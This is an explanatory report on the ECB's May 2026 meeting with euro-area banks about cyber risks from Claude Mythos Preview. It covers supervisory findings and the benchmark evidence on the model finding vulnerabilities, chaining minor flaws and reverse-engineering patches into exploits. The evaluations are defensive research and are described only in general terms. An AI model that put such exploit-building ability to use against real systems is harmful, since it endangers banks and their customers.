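# The ECB's meeting with banks on 26 May 2026 about cyber risks from Claude Mythos Preview

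## How does the ECB supervise banks' cyber security, and what had it found before May 2026?

On 26 May 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, brought those banks together to discuss AI models that can find and attack software flaws far faster than people can. Two days earlier, the Financial Times had reported the plan and named Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, as the main concern. The ECB's Frank Elderson confirmed in a speech on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), that the meeting had taken place the week before. The subject matters to bank customers because a bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to move money. Elderson's example was the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. In 2023 criminals hit its New York branch with ransomware,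 which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds, and the bank reportedly had to send a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

This report uses four terms from computer security. Suppose a bank lets mortgage applicants upload their payslips through its website, using a program it bought from a software company. The program should accept only documents, but because of a programming mistake it also accepts files of commands, which the bank's server then carries out. The mistake is a *vulnerability*. A file written to take advantage of it is an *exploit*. The software company can fix the mistake with an update, called a *patch*, but the patch protects only the banks that have installed it. The vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as the company has no patch for it, either because it doesn't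 know about the mistake or because it hasn't finished fixing it.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of organisations in April 2026, according to *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*, an article on the news site Yellow. Euro-area banks were not in the group. The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* reported that, by the time of the release, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in widely used operating systems and browsers.

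### Which banks, and which supervisors

The ECB has supervised banks since 2014, together with the national authorities of the countries that take part. It supervises the "significant institutions" directly and leaves smaller banks to the national authorities. A bank usually qualifies as significant by holding more than €30 billion in assets, but Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* lists other grounds, such as being among the three most significant banks in a country. The group therefore includes some fairly small banks with correspondingly small IT departments. For example, the ECB (2019) added Šiaulių bankas, the third-largest lender in Lithuania, to its list for 2020. It also reported that it had begun supervising subsidiaries of J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which had moved business to the euro area because of Brexit.

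There were 111 significant institutions by May 2026, according to Elderson's *Interview with Het Financieele Dagblad* (2026), dated 19 May. FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks* reported that they still included units of Wall Street groups. This mattered that month because some US banks could use Mythos. The ECB has authority over these units, and in February it had fined JP Morgan €12.2 million for misreporting its risk-weighted assets, the largest fine in the ECB's history, according to Agence Europe's *Frankfurt institution imposes record €12.2 million fine on JP Morgan* (2026).

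Each significant institution has its own Joint Supervisory Team (JST), with staff from the ECB and the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates. The JST is the bank's regular contact. It proposes the year's inspection programme and, according to the ECB, carries out the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), a regular assessment in which the bank receives a score. The Supervisory Board sits above the JSTs and prepares the ECB's decisions on banks. Claudia Buch chairs the board, and Elderson is its vice-chair. He also sits on the Executive Board, the six people who run the ECB from day to day.

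Supervisors learn about a bank's cyber security mainly from the IT Risk Questionnaire (ITRQ), in which the bank rates its own risks and controls every year, and from much less frequent on-site inspections. In its annual report, the ECB (2026) counted 163 on-site inspections begun in 2025. Of these, 22 dealt with IT risk, each at a different bank, so they covered roughly one significant institution in five. The ECB therefore relies on self-assessment in any given year for much of what it knows about the other banks.

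### What the law requires, and what is only advice

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation, has applied to banks since 17 January 2025. Under DORA, banks must have a working system for managing their IT risks and must report serious IT incidents to their supervisor on standard forms and by fixed deadlines. These reports have replaced the ones the ECB used to collect under its own rules.

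DORA's thresholds for reporting a cyber incident differ from the old ones, so, as Elderson pointed out, the figures for 2025 are not comparable with those of earlier years. This interrupted the ECB's longest series of data on cyber attacks on banks just before AI made it more pressing to know whether they were increasing.

DORA also introduced threat-led penetration testing, in which testers attack a bank as a capable real attacker would, to see whether it notices, responds and recovers. Banks that have to take the test must do so at least every three years (Elizabeth McCaul, 2024). The ECB decides which banks must take it, approves the scope of each test, certifies the test afterwards and follows up on the findings. The first tests under this regime began in 2025.

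The remaining duties concern outside suppliers. A bank has to keep a register of its contracts with IT providers, and its board stays responsible for the risk even when another company runs the system. When the ECB first collected these registers, in 2025, it found that banks increasingly depended on a few hard-to-replace providers, especially cloud companies. Banks in that position have to wait for their suppliers to patch some of the systems they depend on.

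DORA binds banks directly, but much of what the ECB publishes does not. Elderson (2026) explained the difference in an interview of 13 May, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint*. Legal obligations come from EU regulations, and from directives once a country has written them into its own law. The ECB's guides contain *supervisory expectations*, which explain how it interprets and applies those laws, and sometimes *good practices*. A bank can follow none of the good practices and still comply fully with the law, provided it has other arrangements that suit its risks better.

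Banks had complained that the guides worked like rules all the same. Elderson partly agreed. "We are a supervisor, not a rulemaker," he told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. But he acknowledged that a supervisor who arrives at a bank with a list of good practices might give the wrong impression, and said that the ECB still had work to do on this.

However, when a JST finds a shortcoming, it can issue either a non-binding recommendation or a binding requirement. The annual report describes banks that were slow to fix how they collect and report data on their risks. Where initial measures did not bring timely results, the ECB turned to binding ones, with periodic penalty payments as a possible next step. A bank that does not adopt a good practice on patching therefore breaks no rule, but its IT risk management must still comply with DORA, which applies regardless of the ECB's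 meeting.

### The old problems

Before the meeting, Elderson told the Financial Times that the ECB had been raising "a whole range of issues on cyber security" with banks for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026). He said that all of them were still valid and that, because of AI, "they need to be dealt with faster". He did not list the issues in those remarks, but the ECB's publications from 2023 onwards describe much the same faults year after year, and its July 2026 letter to banks leaves little doubt that he meant these. In that letter, the ECB told banks to deal without delay with open findings from inspections, targeted reviews and its 2024 stress test, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

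The ECB's *IT and cybersecurity* (2023) gives the fullest account of the inspections, covering 22 visits between 2020 and 2023 to banks in 11 countries. Inspectors found shortcomings in every area of cyber security, and the ECB called them "more severe and widespread than expected". Many banks had incomplete inventories of their IT equipment and software, which meant they could miss programs that needed patches. Many were also weak at patching and at dividing up their networks to stop an intruder in one part from reaching the others. Some tools for detecting intruders received no data from important systems. Emergency response teams did not always work around the clock, and banks had not fully tested whether they could restore their systems from back-ups.

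Old software made the patching problem worse. In slides from the same year, the ECB (2023) reported that 88% of significant institutions relied on at least one "end-of-life" system for critical activities, up five percentage points from the year before. The maker no longer supports such a system and normally issues no more patches for it, so a newly discovered flaw can stay open until the bank replaces the system or finds a way to shield it. But a single old system was enough to put a bank in the 88%, and the average share of end-of-life systems among those supporting critical activities had fallen from 17% to 12%.

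A year later, little had changed. Banks themselves listed patch management among the areas where they complied least, according to the ECB's *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024), and inspectors kept finding that banks had not scanned all their systems for vulnerabilities. Several banks lacked basic measures for identifying IT risks, and few of those had fixed this in three years. At 8% of institutions, no non-executive board member had IT expertise.

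Banks have reason to be careful with patches. In the same slides, the ECB named changes to IT systems as by far the most common cause of downtime, and a patch is such a change. A bank that rushes a patch into its payment system without testing it may cause an outage.

The banks that inspectors visit may be worse than average, because inspectors do not choose them at random and JSTs ask for some visits out of worry about a particular bank. The ECB also tends to write "many banks" instead of giving a number. However, the questionnaires go to all significant institutions, and in 2023 the ECB found that their results were similar to the inspection findings. In their answers, banks have little reason to make themselves look worse than they are.

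The harm these weaknesses had done is harder to measure. Banks reported 137 significant cyber incidents to the ECB in 2023, up from 77 in 2022, and none had a critical impact. Elderson said in June 2026 that the absence of a disaster was "not a coincidence" and credited years of preparation by banks and supervisors. In 2024 the ECB had explained the lack of critical incidents differently, saying that very severe attacks are rare and the sample was probably too small to contain one. Both explanations can be true, but if the sample was too small, the lack of critical incidents is poor evidence that banks' defences would hold against a stronger attacker.

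Security management again accounted for the largest share of severe IT findings in the 2025 inspections, particularly in protecting data and detecting intruders. The weaknesses persisted after the May meeting. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that 92% of lenders had deficiencies in the 2026 SREP.

### The 2024 stress test

In January 2024 the ECB began an exercise that covered nearly all significant institutions at once. It asked 109 banks how they would respond if every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. Anneli Tuominen, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, explained in *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats* (2024) that preventing every attack is extremely difficult, so the ECB wanted to see whether banks could keep critical services going and recover after a successful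 one.

All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and sent in documents. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited them. According to the ECB (2024), the scenario required a bank to activate its crisis plan, tell customers, suppliers and the police, work out which services the attack would affect, and find workarounds to keep operating. The bank then had to restore its data from back-ups and get the damaged systems running again.

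The ECB announced the outcome in July 2024, but only in general terms. It said banks had response and recovery plans, but that these could be improved. It asked banks to prepare for a wider range of attacks, to make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, and to better assess how much they depend on outside providers and what an attack would cost them. Each bank received its own results privately. These fed into its SREP assessment but did not affect its Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital the ECB advises a bank to hold.

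Elderson said banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings by June 2026. More than a quarter were still open almost two years later, and he did not say how serious those were. The exercise concerned what a bank does once an attacker is inside. It did not measure how quickly banks patch or how hard they are to break into, which is where Mythos seemed likely to make the most difference.

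The test seems to have led some banks to invest more in cyber security. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, by Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, used confidential ECB data to identify "laggards", banks that in 2020 and 2021 had spent less on cyber security than their size, risks and finances would predict. After the ECB first made its plan for the test public in March 2023, laggards raised their investment by about 81% relative to other banks. Since the test carried no capital penalty and the ECB published no bank's results, the researchers conclude that the prospect of close scrutiny was enough to make laggards spend more.

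That conclusion matters for May 2026, when the ECB was again relying on supervisory attention rather than new rules, but it is less certain than it looks from the 81% figure. Three of the six authors work at the ECB. Banks that spent unusually little in two particular years might well have spent more later anyway. Abidi and colleagues' best answer is that the rise came mostly from laggards under heavy scrutiny. However, they measure scrutiny partly by the severity of supervisors' findings, and the banks with the worst findings also had the most to fix. Higher spending also does not necessarily make a bank safer. Laggards reported fewer significant incidents after the test, but Abidi and colleagues acknowledge that the banks' incentives to report may also have changed.

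## Why did Claude Mythos Preview make slow software updates more dangerous?

Banks were slow to patch long before Claude Mythos Preview existed. Some delay was tolerable because experts usually needed days or weeks to turn a software flaw into a working attack. In his interview of 13 May, Elderson said Mythos was well ahead of earlier tools in three ways. It could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own at a speed and scale not seen before. It could combine seemingly minor vulnerabilities into serious attacks that had previously taken teams of experts several days. It could also work back from a patch to the flaw it fixed, and so carry out in hours attacks that used to take weeks.

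Elderson was a little more careful in his speech of 3 June, saying that such tools "appear to be" more advanced and can "help" to reverse-engineer patches. He expected the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw to fall, possibly by orders of magnitude, which would allow many more people to carry out complex attacks. The ECB could not check any of this itself. Burger and Becker of Reuters reported that its president, Christine Lagarde, had said in May that lack of access to the model put the ECB at a disadvantage. The evidence comes from organisations that could test Mythos, chiefly Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

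### Finding flaws and turning them into attacks

Anthropic published its main technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), on 7 April, the day it announced the model. The researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check, and wrote a report if it found something. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but unimportant.

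Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Security professionals checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of the flaws in detail because more than 99% of them still had no patch.

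The jump was larger in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which normally stops an attack on the browser from reaching the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not by themselves take over someone's machine. Mythos Preview also scanned the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, several thousand times. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but other barriers kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. It succeeded only where the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine.

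AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that the press often quoted. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025.

Such exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also took over a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped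 Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos was roughly level with its rivals on AISI's easier isolated exercises.

AISI tested Mythos on small networks that nobody was defending. The model started inside them and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Banks should be well defended, but the ECB's inspectors had found some whose detection tools received no data from important systems. Such gaps in monitoring make a bank more like AISI's test networks.

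Just before the ECB's meeting, The Next Web reported that Mythos had produced working exploits on its first attempt more than 83% of the time, but did not name the test. The figure probably comes from *CyberGym*, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, on which Mythos Preview scored 0.83 with one attempt per task. But CyberGym gives a model the description of a known flaw and asks it to reproduce that flaw by making the program crash. A crash shows that the flaw exists but does not give an attacker control of anything. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also blurs this distinction by describing CyberGym as a test of exploiting flaws.

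*ExploitGym* (2026) is a better guide, because it requires a model to turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview did this for 157 of 898 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Successfully Exploit Real-World Vulnerabilities in ExploitGym Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow such an exploit, as the research group Epoch AI reports in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded with 25–29% of the flaws it could have exploited.

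### How a patch starts a race

A patch reveals the flaw it repairs. In the example of the mortgage website, the patch might add a check that uploaded files are documents. An attacker who compares the old and new versions of the program can see the added check and infer that the old version accepts other files. Once the patch is released, anyone who can read it, and not only someone who discovered the flaw independently, has a possible way into every bank that has not installed it.

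Reading patches used to be slow, specialised work, which gave banks time to install them. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days (publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched) took a month or more to exploit.

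A bank that installs patches on a fixed schedule is exposed for longer when attackers build exploits faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank installs patches every 30 days and that patches come out at random times in between, so the average patch waits 15 days. If attackers need 14 days to build an exploit, the bank is exposed only when a patch waits longer than that. This happens with 16 patches out of 30, and the exposure then lasts up to 16 days, or 8 on average. The average over all patches is 16/30 × 8, or about 4.3 days. If attackers need only half an hour, the average rises to almost 15 days.

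| The bank patches every | Average exposure if attackers need 14 days | Average exposure if attackers need half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.3 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 0 days | 3.5 days |

The bank would have to patch about every eight and a half days to get back to its old exposure of 4.3 days. The attackers' exact speed makes little difference once it is this high. If they need half a day instead of half an hour, a bank that patches monthly is still exposed for about 14.5 days. The calculation assumes that attackers start work the moment a patch appears and go after every flaw. Real attackers would skip many, so the figures measure how long attackers could exploit a flaw and don't predict how often they would.

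When Elderson spoke on 13 May, the published evidence suggested but did not prove that Mythos Preview could work out how to exploit known flaws on its own. Carlini and colleagues had given the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000. But the flaws dated from 2024 and 2025, and in a few cases the model referred to published attack methods, so it may not have worked everything out for itself.

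Xiao and colleagues published better evidence on 8 June, two weeks after the ECB's meeting. They tested AI models on patches for 21 Windows flaws from January and February 2026, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model received what an attacker would have on the day of release, including the old and new versions of the software and Microsoft's short notice about the flaw, but no source code. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system in 18 of the 21 cases, the first after 31 minutes. It then built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, at an average cost of about $2,000. For comparison, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the computers in a fleet.

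Working from 18 patches to Firefox, whose source code is public, the model caused its first crash in about 12 minutes, had its first working exploit in just under an hour, and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published these fixes in its source code a median of 19 days before it released the updated browser, so an attacker could have started before users had anything to install. Banks face the same problem with other open-source software, and installing updates quickly does not solve it.

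An exploit is only one part of an attack. Attackers also have to find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues did not measure how long those steps take. The Windows flaws help only an intruder who can already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox tests used a single component outside the full browser.

Press reports before the meeting said that reverse-engineering a patch takes about 30 minutes. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* attributes this figure to Elderson's remarks to the Financial Times. The closest published measurement, which appeared after he spoke, is 31 minutes, the time to the fastest crash in the Windows test. The half-hour column in the table therefore describes an attacker somewhat faster than any that Xiao and colleagues observed.

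### Why minor flaws could no longer wait

A bank cannot install every patch at once, and each one could cause an outage. Banks have therefore sorted flaws by severity and left the minor ones for longer update cycles. Elderson said on 13 May that flaws once thought minor "must be fixed right away", because Mythos could combine them.

Carlini and colleagues explain how this works with an example from Linux, which keeps its most sensitive data at random places in memory. One flaw might let an attacker change data and another might reveal where it is, but neither is much use alone. With both, the attacker can find and change the data that controls users' permissions. Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four flaws in nearly a dozen working exploits of this sort. Four days before the ECB's meeting, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*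 that this skill at assembling complete attacks had concerned them most in internal testing.

Skilled attackers could always combine flaws, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of flaws. A hypothetical list of 200 minor flaws contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Nearly all of these are useless to an attacker, and a human team has to guess which are worth trying. A model can work through far more of them, so the number of combinations protects a bank less than it used to.

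Predictions of which flaws attackers will use have also become less reliable. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the June test. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for at least one rated "unlikely". A bank that prioritized patches by Microsoft's ratings would have delayed fixing that flaw.

Elderson's advice leaves a bank with hundreds of minor flaws and no obvious place to begin. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two technology companies with access to the model, found the way it combined minor flaws useful for deciding which to fix first. Euro-area banks had to decide without the model.

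### Whose flaws had Mythos exposed?

The euro area's banks had no access to Mythos, and Elderson mentioned no scan of their systems in either his interview or his speech. Readers could wrongly conclude from headlines before the meeting that Mythos had examined these banks and that the ECB was about to give them the results. The Financial Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* described the flaws as "exposed by latest AI models", and Bloomberg Law used nearly the same words.

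Many of the flaws were in software used worldwide, such as operating systems and browsers. Euro-area banks run much of the same software, so their systems have those flaws too and need the patches as they come out.

Mythos had also exposed flaws at a handful of large US banks with access to it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of the model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, the model was finding several hundred to several thousand low- to moderate-risk flaws and combining low-risk flaws into high-risk ones. Banks were patching some flaws within days that they might previously have left for weeks. The findings also put them under pressure to replace ageing software that its makers would soon stop supporting.

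Euro-area banks probably have similar weaknesses, judging by other banks' experience and by data from 2023, when most euro-area banks still relied on some end-of-life systems. The euro-area units of US groups may be an exception, since they may share systems that their parent companies had already scanned.

### How much of the danger was new?

There are good reasons to doubt that Mythos was a breakthrough at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code.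 Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools.

The evidence on exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. This ability matters most for slow patching, because an attacker who starts from a patch already knows where the flaw is and only has to exploit it. So even if the sceptics are right about finding flaws, banks that patch slowly are in more danger than before.

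The security firm TrustedSec accepts in *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* that the model is very good at finding bugs and useful for writing exploits. But it argues that the most dramatic part of the story draws attention away from what matters in most defenders' daily work. This criticism is fair for banks that still lack a full inventory of their software.

The ECB later took much the same view. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter sent to banks' chief executives on 7 July, Buch (2026) wrote that the developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale at which existing ones materialise. Buch also described the shift as long-term and not tied to any single tool. Anthropic had released a modestly stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5, two weeks after the meeting. Its publicly available models were not far behind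 at the first stage of an attack. With its safeguards switched off, Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test, but it could not turn any of them into a complete exploit.

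## What did supervisors ask of banks at the meeting on 26 May?

The ECB does not appear to have published an agenda, minutes or a list of participants for the meeting, and its officials have confirmed only the outline. The ECB brought supervised banks together to discuss what the most capable AI models meant for the banks' resilience and how they should respond, and a US bank with access to Mythos gave a presentation. ECB officials publicly made more specific requests in the weeks around the meeting. Most of these probably came up at the meeting too, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

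### From the newsletter interview to the Zurich speech

In his interview of 13 May in the ECB's supervision newsletter, Elderson called Mythos a "game-changer in cybersecurity" and told banks to look harder for flaws and fix them sooner. He thought the time before such capabilities spread was probably short, "maybe even very short". He did not mention a meeting, but said supervisors were talking to other authorities and the financial industry to get an overview of the whole banking system.

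On Sunday 24 May, the Financial Times reported that the ECB had summoned banks to a "hastily arranged" meeting that Tuesday. The ECB often holds scheduled meetings with banks, but ad hoc meetings on a single issue are relatively rare. The Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had already separately convened bank chief executives to discuss the cyber risks from Mythos, according to The Next Web.

The Financial Times reported that the ECB planned to stress how serious the threat was, urge banks to speed up work on protecting their IT systems, and urge US banks using the new models to share information with their European rivals. Elderson described the aims more gently in the same article, saying he wanted to listen to banks' own assessments, let them share experiences, and underline the importance of the issue.

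He also compared the pace of banks' work to musical tempos, saying that "andante", a walking pace, "may have been good enough, but we need to go to presto", which is very fast. Elderson was referring to all the security issues the ECB had been raising for years, not only patching. The comparison conveyed urgency without committing the ECB to a deadline, and he used it again in Zurich on 3 June. However, the suggestion that the earlier pace may have been good enough is more lenient than the ECB's own inspection findings. Elderson said in the same Zurich speech that AI was exposing weaknesses "that were too often tolerated for too long", and the banks with those weaknesses had been moving too slowly even before Mythos.

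The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group whose members include many of the largest banks, made its own requests to the ECB in a letter dated 26 May, the day of the meeting.

The first official account came on Wednesday 27 May from Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president. According to Canepa of Reuters, he told reporters that a US bank with access to Mythos had given a presentation at the meeting, and that banks had to invest more in cyber security. He may have been talking to reporters about the ECB's half-yearly *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026), whose foreword he signed, but Canepa does not mention the review.

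A week later, Elderson confirmed the meeting in a speech at a Goldman Sachs conference in Zurich. He said it was about the implications of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) and "the practical actions needed in response". He said the ECB would next write to the chief executives of all the banks, then follow up with individual banks.

He gave a little more detail in Madrid on 19 June, in a public conversation with Alejandra Kindelán, chair of the Spanish Banking Association. In the published version, Elderson and Kindelán's *Fireside chat* (2026), he calls the meeting an "industry workshop" that brought together "all banks under our supervision", and says the ECB planned to collect good practices from banks so that others could learn from them.

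"Workshop" is a much milder word than "summons", and Elderson had reason to prefer it, since he had told his audience in Zurich that he wanted to create a sense of urgency, not alarm. But it also fits the other evidence better. One would expect a workshop to include a presentation by one bank to the others, and to have the aims Elderson had described beforehand. The Financial Times may still be right that the ECB arranged the meeting in a hurry.

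### What the ECB wanted banks to do

The table lists the main requests that ECB officials made in public between 13 May and 19 June, and shows how strong the evidence is that each came up at the meeting.

| Request | When officials made it publicly | Evidence that it came up on 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about threats and flaws | 13 May, 24 May, 3 June | The Financial Times reported the plan, and de Guindos confirmed that a US bank gave a presentation |
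| Install patches faster | 13 May, 24 May | The Financial Times reported a plan to urge faster work on IT security, and Elderson stressed patches in the same article |
| Invest more in cyber security | 27 May, 3 June, 19 June | De Guindos called for it when he talked about the meeting, but did not clearly say that the ECB had asked for it there |
| Treat minor flaws as urgent | 13 May | No direct evidence |
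| Use existing AI tools to find flaws | 13 May | No direct evidence |
| Make the board take ownership | 3 June, 19 June | No direct evidence |
| Watch outside suppliers more closely | 3 June | No direct evidence |
| Plan for failures of shared infrastructure | 13 May, 3 June | No direct evidence |

The ECB probably raised at least one of the last five requests in the discussion of "practical actions", though there is no direct evidence that it did. Elderson had made three of them less than two weeks before the meeting, and he made the other two about a week after it. No published source shows which ones the ECB raised, how firmly it put them, or whether banks objected.

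**Sharing information.** A US bank could tell euro-area banks, which had no access to Mythos, what kinds of flaws the model had found in similar systems and which repairs the bank had decided to bring forward. Elderson suggested on 13 May that other banks might learn from the "shifting priorities" of those with access. He also recommended EU and national cyber security authorities as sources of information, such as CERT-EU, which helps protect the EU's own institutions. In Zurich he explained that many threats are similar across banks, so a warning from one can help the rest.

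By then, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had permission to share their findings outside the programme, according to The Next Web. But telling competitors about unrepaired flaws is risky for a bank, so the US bank may have shared only general lessons, such as how it reorganised its patching.

Elderson told the Financial Times that banks needed processes for applying patches "much faster than what is now seen as market practice", because attackers might need only minutes to work out the flaw from the patch. He did not give a target in days. He also did not say, there or in Zurich, how a bank should weigh speed against the risk that a hurried patch causes an outage. The 2024 CrowdStrike incident, which he cited in Zurich, shows that this risk is real. A defective update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed computers in many industries, including finance.

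Elderson wanted banks to "redouble their efforts" to find vulnerabilities, even minor ones, with the AI tools already available to them. This was because attackers might soon have something like Mythos, and banks should find their flaws first. But a bank that follows this advice will have more flaws to fix and less time to fix each one. It will need more people to test and install patches, and probably more planned interruptions to its services.

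A bank's head of IT usually cannot approve all this alone, which helps explain why Elderson addressed the board. In Zurich he called the new models "a firm-wide strategic challenge" and said that boards had to provide resources to match. He suggested that banks use their current high profits to pay for the work, which would take several years.

De Guindos wanted small banks to spend more as well. Elderson admitted that small and medium-sized banks might find this difficult, but said that this was no reason not to act and that the ECB could help them by passing on good practices. He also thought that better defences at banks had pushed many attackers towards less prepared industries. He did not apply this argument to small banks, but if he was right, attackers who do target banks may well prefer the weaker ones.

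**Suppliers and shared infrastructure.** A bank with excellent security can still stop working if its cloud provider or telephone network fails. Elderson listed payment systems, electricity and water among the other services that attackers might target. He was particularly concerned that a flaw in one widely used piece of infrastructure could disrupt a whole industry at once. In Zurich he called for closer monitoring of the outside companies that banks depend on.

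On 13 May he had already asked banks to update their resilience plans because severe disruptions had become more likely. A plan might assume that a bank can switch to a second data centre if the first fails. Switching would not help if an attack had disabled a telecoms company that both centres relied on.

Elderson said on 13 May that each bank's measures should comply with DORA and depend on its own situation and risks. The ECB's good practices are not binding, so the meeting seems to have created no new legal duties.

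### Reports that went further than the evidence

Several articles presented what the ECB planned to tell banks as an account of the meeting. IT Security Guru's *ECB Urges Banks to Tackle AI Security Threats* (2026), published the day after the meeting, reported that officials "have warned" banks about Mythos, but it also quoted a software executive who referred to a meeting at which the ECB "plans to warn" them. The rest of the article is mostly comments from companies that sell security products, so it adds no evidence about what supervisors told banks.

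CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* described the meeting as the end of a "weeks-long inspection" and reported that de Guindos told the meeting that banks were broadly not ready. But Canepa, whose report is closer to the source, wrote that the ECB had been "quizzing" banks about their preparedness for weeks and that de Guindos made his remarks to reporters a day after the meeting. "Inspection" is misleading because an ECB inspection is a formal procedure that ends in findings about a particular bank. De Guindos thought that banks should spend more, but the remarks Canepa quotes do not include an overall verdict on whether they were ready.

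Other articles made the ECB's position sound firmer than it was. The Reuters headline *ECB to ask banks for targeted measures to counter AI risk* differs slightly from what Elderson said in Zurich. He promised to ask all banks for "proactive measures", with targeted follow-up with individual banks later.

By 29 May, the ECB had been more outspoken in public than US regulators, but it had not yet sent the letter formally setting out what it expected of banks on AI-enabled threats. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, was therefore premature in contrasting the ECB that day with US regulators, who had set "no formal expectations".

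The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* made the most consequential claims. It reported that the ECB had issued a formal statement "on Wednesday" and that banks had until the end of 2026 to show they were ready. A bank that believed this would have thought it had a fixed and rather generous deadline.

It is unclear which Wednesday the article means. If it was 27 May, the ECB's known remarks from that day are those de Guindos made to reporters, and Canepa mentions no deadline in them. The article also does not mention the meeting, which would be strange the day after it. Much of the content resembles Elderson's interview of 13 May, also a Wednesday, and the article quotes a line from that interview almost word for word. But it dates the line to "earlier this month", which suggests that the Wednesday statement came after the interview. The Next Web may have treated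 the interview, or press reports about it, as a new announcement.

Whichever day it was, there is little reason to believe the ECB set that deadline. The article does not name an ECB document that contains it, and Elderson did not mention it in Zurich or Madrid, where he said the letter to chief executives was still to come. That letter later gave each bank until 31 October 2026 to submit an action plan. A bank could meet this deadline long before its systems were ready, since it only had to explain what it would do.

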